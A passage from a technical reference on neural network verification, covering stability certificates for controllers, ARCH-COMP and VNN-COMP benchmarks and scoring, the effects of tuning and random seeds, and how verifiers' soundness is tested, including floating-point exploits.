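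A proof of both conditions can still be worthless, because both hold automatically if V is positive everywhere, which leaves the feasible region empty. Yang and colleagues report that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region and sometimes makes it disappear. An engineer therefore needs to know the size of the region as well as the verification result.

### A drone that returns to its target

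LSNC-ReLU concerns stability, which means that a system returns to its target after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step:

V(F(x)) < V(x)

If this holds throughout the set where V(x) < c, and V also falls fast enough, the system moves to the target from anywhere in that set. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

The benchmark's controller and Lyapunov function come from the method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024). The method computes guaranteed bounds during training and splits the difficult parts of the input region, so that the finished network is easier to verify and the proven region of attraction is larger. The system is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables.

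The proposers simplified the problem by having each instance cover only a randomly chosen ring, c1 < V(x) < c2. A proof for one ring shows that V decreases there, but the drone may then enter a range of values that nobody has checked. Proving stability requires rings that cover every level from c down to a small neighbourhood of the target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the decrease in 68 of the 80 rings and found counterexamples in the other 12, while no other tool proved it in any ring.

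The proposers also replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which removed the sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation. Yang and colleagues likewise train networks to represent dynamics.

For example, suppose the car's brakes reduce its speed by only 0.5 metres per second each second, half as much as in the model. A car that starts 9 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second is in the proven set, but it reaches the wall after four seconds, still moving at 1 metre per second.

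A stricter specification can allow for such errors. If the model's next state is wrong by at most e, and V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, the second cersyve condition becomes

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(F(x)) ≤ −L·e

For the car, the speed is wrong by at most e = 0.5 metres per second and V rises by L = 3 for each extra metre per second, so V must be −1.5 or less after each step. V is 0 after the first step from 9 metres, so a verifier would reject the certificate. The same margin works for stability, where the condition becomes V(F(x)) < V(x) − L·e. Someone still has to establish e by measuring or analysing the real machine.

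### Closed-loop proofs at ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying systems with continuous motion, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks without ranking them. Differential equations describe the system being controlled, and a network usually updates the control command at fixed intervals. The tools compute a set that contains every state the system could reach and check whether this set meets the requirement.

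In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, it has to satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego

where x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the two cars and v_ego is the speed of the one behind. All four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, proved this in less than four seconds each. But according to the benchmark's equations, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds end. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the braking, whereas a set like d ≥ 3v would cover all later moments.

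VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. At the start, the aircraft is descending and is 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, and the two will lose their horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The requirement is that they are more than 100 feet apart vertically after each of the first ten seconds, however the pilot responds within the permitted accelerations. To simplify this, the tools assumed that the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

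| Initial descent | Middle acceleration (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach) | Closest approach (CORA, CROWN-Reach) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proven | proven |
| 22.5 feet per second | proven | false |
| 25.5 feet per second | false | false |
| 28.5 feet per second | false | false |

The last two rows don't show a fault in the networks. The strongest climb the benchmark allows is an upward acceleration of a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at a steady 25.5 feet per second would lose 51 feet in two seconds, and this climb reduces that loss by only 21.5 feet. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder can therefore be at most 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, whatever the networks advise.

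The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. These violations don't meet that definition, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose their horizontal separation. The proofs also have a gap, because a pilot who always approaches as fast as possible may not be the worst case. A different response could lead to different advice a second later.

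A verification result can depend on details outside the network, such as how often a controller updates its command. One benchmark requires a controller to bring a pendulum below a certain angle within half a second and keep it there. Three tools proved that a network meets this requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found a violation for the same network.

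Closed-loop proofs are hard because overestimating the reachable states in one step enlarges the starting set for the next. The controllers have no more than a thousand neurons, yet a spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. Simulations suggest that its controller is safe, but JuliaReach could prove it safe only after halving the range of starting velocities.

### Who checks the requirement?

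A verifier can't detect that a requirement is unreasonable or has the wrong units. For example, Sasaki and colleagues list an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound. They presumably mean feet per minute. Someone who knows the application has to find such errors, but VNN-COMP's published rules don't assign this to anyone, and the tool builders who vote on the benchmarks aren't necessarily experts on pumps or power grids.

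Certification authorities could provide an outside check. Collins says aircraft makers will need high-assurance methods to get approval for safety-critical functions based on machine learning. It considers checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023, so at least one regulator has taken an interest in such proofs. Taking an interest is still far from approving a product on the basis of a proof, and Collins describes its benchmark as a use case for future avionics.

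Of the five benchmarks, the error limit for database indexes is the closest to practical use, provided that the verified network is the one in service. Collins's if-then properties could support part of a certification case once engineers have justified the ranges with records of real wear and failures. A grid operator would need realistic loads and a tolerance based on reserves before using the grid benchmark's specification. Cersyve has the strongest kind of specification because its conditions cover all later moments, but it needs a reliable limit on its model's error. LSNC-ReLU needs the same kind of limit and complete coverage of its region.

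### Tasks without a written rule

These examples may be easier to specify than most, because their inputs have known meanings and engineers already have rules for limiting their outputs. Most perception tasks have no such rules, which is essentially the reason CAISAR's developers gave for the prominence of local robustness.

This is a good defence of robustness benchmarks for image classifiers. But a perception network is often part of a system that does have a rule. The cruise controller, for instance, receives the exact distance to the car in front. If a camera network g estimated that distance instead, an engineer could repeat the closed-loop proof with estimates that are wrong by up to e metres, and look for the largest e at which the car still keeps its distance. The camera network would then have a numerical requirement:

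|g(image) − true distance| ≤ e

Engineers can test the accuracy of a network's distance estimates on photographs with measured distances. To prove that the estimates are accurate, they would need a description of every image the camera might record, with the true distance for each.

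## How are verifiers scored and compared?

VNN-COMP combines each verifier's results on thousands of instances into one score. The scoring rules, the hardware and the settings that each team chooses all affect which tool ranks first. When researchers compare networks instead of verifiers, the random seed used in training can affect the results as much as the training method.

### Points and penalties

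A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" earns nothing. For each benchmark, the organisers then compare the tool's points with those of the best tool:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

The final score is the sum of these benchmark scores, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

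One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, which discourages guessing. If an answer is right with probability q, a tool can expect to gain 10q − 150(1 − q) points by giving it, which is positive only if q is above 93.75%, or 15 in 16. Guessing can still raise a tool's expected score on some benchmarks. If a strong attack finds no counterexample, and more than 15 in 16 such properties are true, a tool would gain on average by claiming a proof it doesn't have. The organisers would notice only when another tool produced a valid counterexample.

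The penalty lowers a tool's score far more on small benchmarks than on large ones. On safeNLP, a tool with 1,079 correct answers and one wrong one gets 10,640 of the possible 10,800 points, so it still scores 98.5. On cersyve, which has 12 instances, a tool with 11 correct answers and one wrong one gets 110 − 150 = −40 points, fewer than if it had not taken part.

Scores appear to have a lower limit of 0, although the printed rules don't mention one. Agate, an unfinished tool, settled 254 instances and gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, yet its final score is 0 rather than a large negative number. If the limit applies to each benchmark separately, a tool whose score on a benchmark has fallen to 0 loses nothing by making further mistakes there.

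Scaling every benchmark to 100 also gives single instances very unequal weights. If the best tool solves everything, one cersyve instance is worth 100/12, or about 8.3 points of the final score. That is 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance, which is worth 100/1,080, or about 0.09 points. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 by 65.4 points, so it would have come second if it had failed on eight cersyve instances or about 700 safeNLP instances.

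Weighting benchmarks equally is still reasonable. If every instance counted the same, safeNLP alone would account for almost a third of the points in the regular track, and proposers could increase their influence by submitting many quick instances.

Because the scores are relative, a tool's score can fall even if its own results haven't changed. A tool that solves 40 instances of a benchmark scores 80 if the best tool solves 50, but 40 if the best tool solves 100, so scores from different years are not comparable. Hard benchmarks also count as much as easy ones. If the best tool solves only five instances of a benchmark, each is worth 20 points.

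### The 2026 ranking

These are the results of the regular track in 2026:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | graphics card |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | graphics card |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | graphics card |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | graphics card |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | graphics card |
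| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | graphics card |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | graphics card |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | graphics card |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | processors only |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | graphics card |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | processors only |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | processors only |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | graphics card |

Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV and CORA but finished behind both. It entered only 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered 19 and CORA 13. Bright averaged about 91 points per benchmark entered, compared with 81 for CORA and 60 for NNV.

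The final score therefore favors tools that handle many benchmarks, which suits a user who wants one tool for many kinds of network. Someone with a single kind of network would learn more from the results on the most similar benchmark. Averaging each tool's score over the benchmarks it entered isn't a fair replacement for the total, because a team can skip benchmarks on which its tool does badly.

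The scoring formula can affect how verifiers rank. When Kaulen and colleagues applied an alternative scoring scheme in their report on the 2025 competition, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. The other five places stayed the same.

### Time and hardware

Until 2024, tools could earn a time bonus. The organisers dropped it in 2025, so an answer after one second now scores the same as one just before the time limit. They still measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust the limits accordingly. In 2026, startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, ACT would have lost more than half of the 20 seconds allowed for each safeNLP instance.

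The ranking no longer depends on differences of a few seconds, which hardly matter to a user. But a tool that is ten times as fast as its rivals also gains nothing on a benchmark that they all finish within the time limit. Speed now helps a tool only in meeting that limit, which the benchmark's proposers set.

Teams can choose from three equally priced machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have 32 and 8 virtual processors, with one graphics card each. Using identical machines would favour the tools written for that type of hardware, since some tools can't use a graphics card. Equal prices let the competition compare what a user gets for the same money, but a tool's score then reflects both its algorithm and how well its programmers used the hardware.

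Ten of the 13 tools ran on the same type of machine with a graphics card in 2026, and the three that used only processors came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. These rankings don't prove that a graphics card is necessary for a good result, because PyRAT came third on the processor-only machine in 2025 and third again with a graphics card in 2026.

The rental price also leaves out software licences. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for some benchmarks, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB.

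Many users have thousands of queries. König points out that a CPU-based tool can work on a separate query on each core, while a tool that relies on a graphics card uses the whole card for one query. A tool that is slower on a single query could therefore be faster on a large batch. The competition's organisers list a batch mode among their ideas for future years.

### Does one tool dominate?

A ranking doesn't show whether the lower-placed tools solve instances that the winner can't. This was the main question in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König et al., first published in 2024), a study of eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers.

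The team ran each verifier with its default settings, as an engineer might after installing it. Five of the verifiers run only on CPUs, three use a GPU, and none could handle every network. Each query had a time limit of one hour. The team used 7,900 queries at the main radius of 0.012 and repeated the tests at eight other radii between 0.004 and 0.04.

Besides counting solved queries and measuring running time, the team used two measures of what a tool adds to the others. If s(V) is the number of queries that at least one tool in a set V solves, the marginal contribution of tool v is

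MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solves. This measure can be misleading when two tools are alike. If tools A and B solve the same 100 queries and tool C solves 20 others, A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, although removing both would leave those 100 queries unsolved.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging how much v adds across all possible orders of adding the tools one at a time. When the score is the number of solved queries, this is the same as splitting one point per query equally among the tools that solve it. In the example, A and B get 50 each and C gets 20.

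The table shows results for ReLU networks at the main radius, with 2,500 queries per dataset. "Only this tool" means no other tool of the same hardware type solved the query.

| Tool | MNIST: solved | MNIST: only this tool | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Processors only** | | | | |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
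| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| **Graphics card** | | | | |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

No tool performed best on every set of networks. BaDNB, an earlier tool from the OVAL team, solved the most CIFAR-10 queries but only about half as many MNIST queries as α,β-CROWN. At least one of the other two graphics-card tools also solved every MNIST query that α,β-CROWN solved. On MNIST networks with tanh functions instead of ReLUs, the processor-based VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN solved 497 and VeriNet solved none.

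The best tool depends on the kind of network, which supports König's conclusion that the tools strongly complement each other, but combining tools added less than that conclusion implies. All the ReLU tools of one hardware type together solved 1% to 6% more queries than the best of them alone. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST queries, 18 more than VeriNet alone solved in an hour.

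Some of the differences also come from software problems rather than the algorithms. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it rejects images stored in a certain array format. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with mostly undefined errors on some CIFAR-10 networks. Such errors matter to an engineer who uses a tool as it comes, but they are weak evidence of which method is best. About 96% of the CIFAR-10 queries that the graphics-card tools settled had counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead there is mainly in finding counterexamples.

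To compare the two hardware types, the team looked up hourly rental prices for similar machines, which were $0.0464 for processor-only machines and $2.176 for those with a graphics card. It then divided the time limit for the graphics-card tools by 46.9, the ratio of these prices, leaving about 77 seconds per query. Under this limit, α,β-CROWN lost only two of its 2,247 MNIST results and nine of its 1,828 CIFAR-10 results. The graphics-card tools were often the most economical choice, but Marabou had the largest marginal contribution on MNIST ReLU networks when the team combined all nine radii. The team calls this comparison illustrative because it didn't run the experiments on the priced machines.

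König analysed the results of the 2022 competition in the same way and found a different pattern. α,β-CROWN solved 951 instances, far more than either of the other two GPU-based tools in the analysis, MN-BaB and VeriNet. VeriNet solved a few convolutional and residual instances that α,β-CROWN missed, but every instance that VeriNet or MN-BaB solved was also solved by at least one other GPU-based tool. The main exception to α,β-CROWN's dominance was the CPU-based Marabou, which solved 36 instances in the same category that no other tool solved.

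König attributes the contrast mostly to the choice of networks, because the 2022 competition used only 17 for local robustness on images. Another plausible reason is that the competing teams had adapted their tools to the benchmarks, while his study used default settings. Since both the networks and the settings differed, the results can't show which mattered more.

The 2026 results suggest that one verifier, α,β-CROWN, dominates the others, at least among tuned tools on the competition's problems. Its score is high enough that it must have been at or near the top on almost every benchmark. It left 209 instances of the regular track unsolved, so all the other tools together could add at most 209. Repeating König's study with current versions and default settings would show whether an engineer outside the competition can expect α,β-CROWN to dominate too.

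### How much of a result is tuning?

Teams see the benchmarks before they submit their tools, and many use different settings for different benchmarks. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT can also switch methods between benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's developers publish their competition version separately and ask people to use it only to reproduce the competition's results. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, said in 2025 that their tool needs no tuning. The rankings therefore depend partly on how well some teams chose their settings, while other teams used defaults.

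König, van Rijn and Hoos measured in 2022 how much settings can affect the performance of two older verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Both translate a query into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general solver with many settings. An automated search for good settings reduced average processor time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. A configuration that solved one instance 500 times as fast as the default could time out on another, so the team combined several configurations.

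α,β-CROWN also has many settings, and Kaulen and Hoos published a paper on configuring it automatically in the proceedings of the 2026 symposium that hosts the competition. The factors for MIPVerify and Venus may not carry over to it, because it relies mainly on bound propagation.

Even a tenfold speedup may have little effect on a competition score because, without a time bonus, it counts only when the verifier solves an instance it would otherwise have timed out on. In König's price comparison, α,β-CROWN lost 0.3% of its results with 1/47 of the time. The effect of speed could be larger on the competition's benchmarks, because proposers often select instances that are neither too easy nor too hard.

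The organisers' ideas for future competitions include reducing tuning. They could measure the effect of tuning by running each tool twice, once with the team's settings and once with the defaults that a new user would get. They could also test the tools on networks that no team has seen.

### Tuning in comparisons of networks

Researchers who develop certified training use verifiers to compare networks, and tuning affects their results too. These methods combine two goals, high ordinary accuracy and high certified accuracy, and improving one usually harms the other. MTL-IBP, for example, trains a network to reduce

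α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

where L_ver is the worst-case error according to interval bounds, L_adv is the error on images altered by an attack, and α is a weight that the researcher chooses. A different α gives a different compromise.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to the usual practice of reporting only one trade-off between standard and certified accuracy per method, and compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each of four main methods and each test problem, they ran an automated search three times, with 100 trials each, over settings such as the learning rate, the weights and the radius used in training. They used fast, approximate verifiers during the search and α,β-CROWN for the final results.

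The new networks were better than the published ones in nearly all cases. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the older method CROWN-IBP gained almost 6% in ordinary accuracy over the best earlier result. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about 2% on both measures. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, all four methods contributed to the joint front, including the plain interval method introduced by Gowal and colleagues in 2018. Part of the apparent progress since then came from better tuning of the newer methods.

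A second problem is that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final results. Kaulen and colleagues call this clearly problematic but did it too in their main experiments, to compare their results with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Every resulting front was strictly worse, so the published figures overstate how well the networks do on new images. If the networks also trained on fewer images in this second search, part of the drop may come from that.

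Their advice on time limits should reduce the computation needed for such comparisons. When they cut the limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, the fronts stayed the same. At ε = 2/255, verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Reducing the number of tuning trials did more harm than shortening the time limit, so they recommend using computation for tuning rather than for long proofs.

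### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST and ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. Then they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

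The networks were almost equally accurate. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference from the average, was 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. The share of images with a robustness proof varied far more:

| Dataset | ε | Average share proven robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
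| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from about 2 to 10 percentage points. None of the 11 papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the variation between seeds.

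If seeds matter this much, comparing one network per method is hopeless. For a standard deviation σ and n networks per method, the 95% margin for the difference between two averages is about

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

With σ = 11.8, the margin is 33 points for one network per method and 10 points for ten. Reducing it to 5 points would take 43 networks per method, or 257 if σ = 28.9.

But these standard deviations may not apply to the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their networks for accuracy alone, whereas certified training optimizes every network for provable robustness, which could easily reduce the variation. Testing the papers' claims would require retraining networks with the same methods and several seeds. Le and Cao describe their work as preliminary and plan to include more seeds and other kinds of network.

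The MNIST figures also depend on the radius. As it increases from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of images with proofs falls from 82% to 22%. Two networks whose proofs fail at slightly different radii will therefore have very different shares at a radius in between, even though the radii themselves differ little. Le and Cao count proofs and don't separate images with counterexamples from images on which the verifier ran out of time, so some of the networks may only be harder to verify, not less robust.

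Much of the variation on the Mars images may come from the small number of test images. If ten networks all had a true rate of 62% and their results on 100 images were independent, the standard deviation would still be about 4.9 points, close to the observed 5.9. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Le and Cao take the low value as a sign that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new images, but a low correlation is expected when the true differences are this small and each half has only 50 images.

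A developer who plans to use one particular network can still rely on the proofs about it, even if training with other seeds would have given different results. Variation between seeds matters when claiming that one training method works better than another.

### What a comparison should report

A ranking at a single time limit does not show how the order would change with more or less time. A curve of the number of instances solved against running time lets readers choose their own limit, and the competition's reports already include such curves. The hardware description should include the price, the licences and the number of queries run at once, since a CPU-based tool can look slow or economical depending on that number.

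The useful details to report about tuning are the number of trials, the computing time they took and whether the instances used for tuning also count towards the result. A team that tuned its settings by hand can at least publish the results with default settings next to the tuned ones.

Readers also need to know how the instances were selected, and with which tool. Challenging Certified Training includes 18 instances that were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed on them, and some of these may be easy for a verifier that works differently. No instances were chosen because another tool had failed on them, so the selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. Selecting instances at random, or based on the results of several tools, would be fairer.

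Unsolved cases can change the conclusion when researchers compare networks. Two of the networks behind the same benchmark are CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2/255. One has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of the images unsolved, and a wider version has 60.3%, with 14.3% unsolved. If all the unsolved properties were true, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust even though it is harder to prove robust.

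A paper that makes claims about a training method should give the number of seeds and the spread of the results, and state whether the reported network is typical or the best of several. Researchers who pick the best of ten seeds on the test images are tuning on the test set, so the result will probably be worse on new images.

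## How do we know that a verifier's answer is correct?

Every ranking of verifiers assumes that their answers are correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. When a verifier reports that it has proved a property, it usually outputs only "unsat", with no record of the cases and bounds it used, so the only way to check the result is to repeat the work with another verifier.

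### Proofs that nobody checks

On most of the competition's instances, nobody knows the true answer in advance. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept the sat verdict if it comes with a valid counterexample and the unsat verdict if it doesn't. An incorrect unsat verdict therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

No tool found a valid counterexample to any of the 484 properties in four of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 (NN4Sys, VGGNet16, ViT and Yolo). A program that printed "unsat" for all 484 without opening the network files would have scored 400 points and finished ahead of Agate.

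SobolBox samples inputs and runs optimisers to estimate the range of a network's outputs, and it reports unsat if that range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox's developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited 204 of them. On LinearizeNN, SobolBox got the full score for 59 such answers and one counterexample, the same score as the tools that had proved those 59 properties. NNV's developers say that one of their methods, meant for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

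ACT's results on the ViT benchmark are harder to judge. On CIFAR100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On ViT, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but a bug could also explain these results. Its developers compare its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which can expose a wrong bound but can't show that every bound is right. The proposers of the ViT benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most images with known counterexamples.

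These answers also affected other tools' scores, since scores are relative to the best result. α,β-CROWN got 61.5 points on ViT instead of 100, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points it missed in the regular track.

### Logic puzzles with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU because verifiers can contain bugs. The benchmark turns each of 100 random logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into a network. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU for every clause and two for every variable.

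The encoding described earlier, in which each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, is easiest to follow on a formula with two variables and two terms per clause instead of three:

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (p or not q)

The only solution is to make both p and q true. The first output starts at 1 and loses 1 for every clause that is false:

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p)

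The second output is zero only if both inputs are exactly 0 or 1:

y2 = ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q) − 2·ReLU(q − ½)

The query is whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Adding a fourth clause, (not p or not q), makes the formula unsatisfiable and subtracts ReLU(p + q − 1) from y1.

| p, q | y1 with three clauses | y1 with four clauses | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
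| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three clauses, the input (1, 1) meets both conditions, so the verdict is sat. With four clauses, only (½, ½) reaches y1 = 1, and that input fails the second condition, so the verdict is unsat.

This construction is a strict test of a verifier's arithmetic. Since y1 cannot exceed 1 and y2 cannot fall below 0, a solution must make y1 exactly 1 and y2 exactly 0. If a rounding error lowered a verifier's upper limit on y1 to 0.9999999, the verifier would wrongly "prove" that the first formula has no solution.

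In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer for all 100 formulas. CORA got 99 right and received one penalty. SuperSimple got 65 right and received 14 penalties, perhaps because of rounding errors like this one, or because its counterexamples failed the organisers' check.

SAT ReLU contains no convolutions or transformers, so a perfect result on it is weak evidence that a tool handles other kinds of network correctly. The tool could still have a serious bug in the code it uses for ViT.

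ReLUSplitter provides another way to test verifiers. It rewrites a network without changing the function it computes, so the correct verdicts stay the same. If a verifier proves a property of the original network but reports a counterexample for the rewritten one, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Hidden counterexamples

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers on larger networks. The benchmark has 60 instances on two image-sized networks, one of them with convolutions and residual connections. The team planted counterexamples in some of the instances, so a verifier that claims to prove one of those is wrong. The team also tried to make the counterexamples hard to find with standard attacks such as projected gradient descent.

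The idea comes from *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, who developed a special training method for this purpose. A made-up margin with two inputs shows why such a counterexample can be hard to find:

m(x) = 1 − 200·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.19)

Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5). The corner (0.6, 0.4) is a counterexample, because the margin there is 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1. But the margin is exactly 1 on all but 1/800 of the square, and counterexamples fill only 1/3,200 of it. A gradient-based attack that starts in the flat part has no direction to move in, because the gradient there is zero. A sound verifier can't prove the property, though it may fail to reach an answer.

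These are the results on SoundnessBench in 2026:

| Tool | Proofs credited | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Five tools each got credit for exactly 14 proofs, so probably 14 properties are true and the other 46 have planted counterexamples. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent, found none of them, so they are hidden from at least one ordinary attack. CORA also found none, but it met the only requirement for soundness, which is to claim no false proofs.

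NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN received nine penalties in total, but the competition's tables count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so the penalties don't prove that either tool is unsound. The 2026 scores apparently relied on the counterexamples that the tools found, so a false proof on an instance with a planted counterexample could have gone unpenalised if no other tool found that counterexample. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future.

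### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, which has a surprising effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The result depends on the order of the operations. In the more precise 64-bit format, both lines give 1.

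Somebody could use this calculation to build a hidden switch that makes a network behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic would detect only the good behaviour, and its proof would not apply to a device that computes in 32 bits and adds in the first order.

Researchers have exploited this gap. Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that a specially built network could make a verifier that was complete in theory give a wrong answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs to an ordinary trained network that broke robustness claims made with a complete verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations on the machine running them,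 and got wrong answers from every verifier they tested.

Rounding normally changes an ordinary network's output only slightly, but it can reverse a verdict when the worst margin is close to zero. For the small classifier from the start of this reference, the worst margin at ε = 0.1 is 0.1, which is far larger than any rounding error in so short a calculation. At ε = 0.11249, the worst margin is only 0.00008. That is still larger than the rounding error in such a small network, but an error of this size is plausible in a network with millions of operations.

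A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes its result correct for the network in real arithmetic. To cover the network as it runs on a device, the verifier must also prove that the margin stays above r, the largest error that rounding could cause on that device. Finding a reliable r is difficult because graphics cards and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders.

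The competing tools have made only partial progress on floating-point soundness. PyRAT maintains it, according to the description Kaulen and colleagues published in 2025. The 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim may not cover all its results. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but its description includes no claim of floating-point soundness.

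### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Until 2025 the organisers accepted a counterexample if it missed the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Such a tolerance can make two contradictory answers correct at once.

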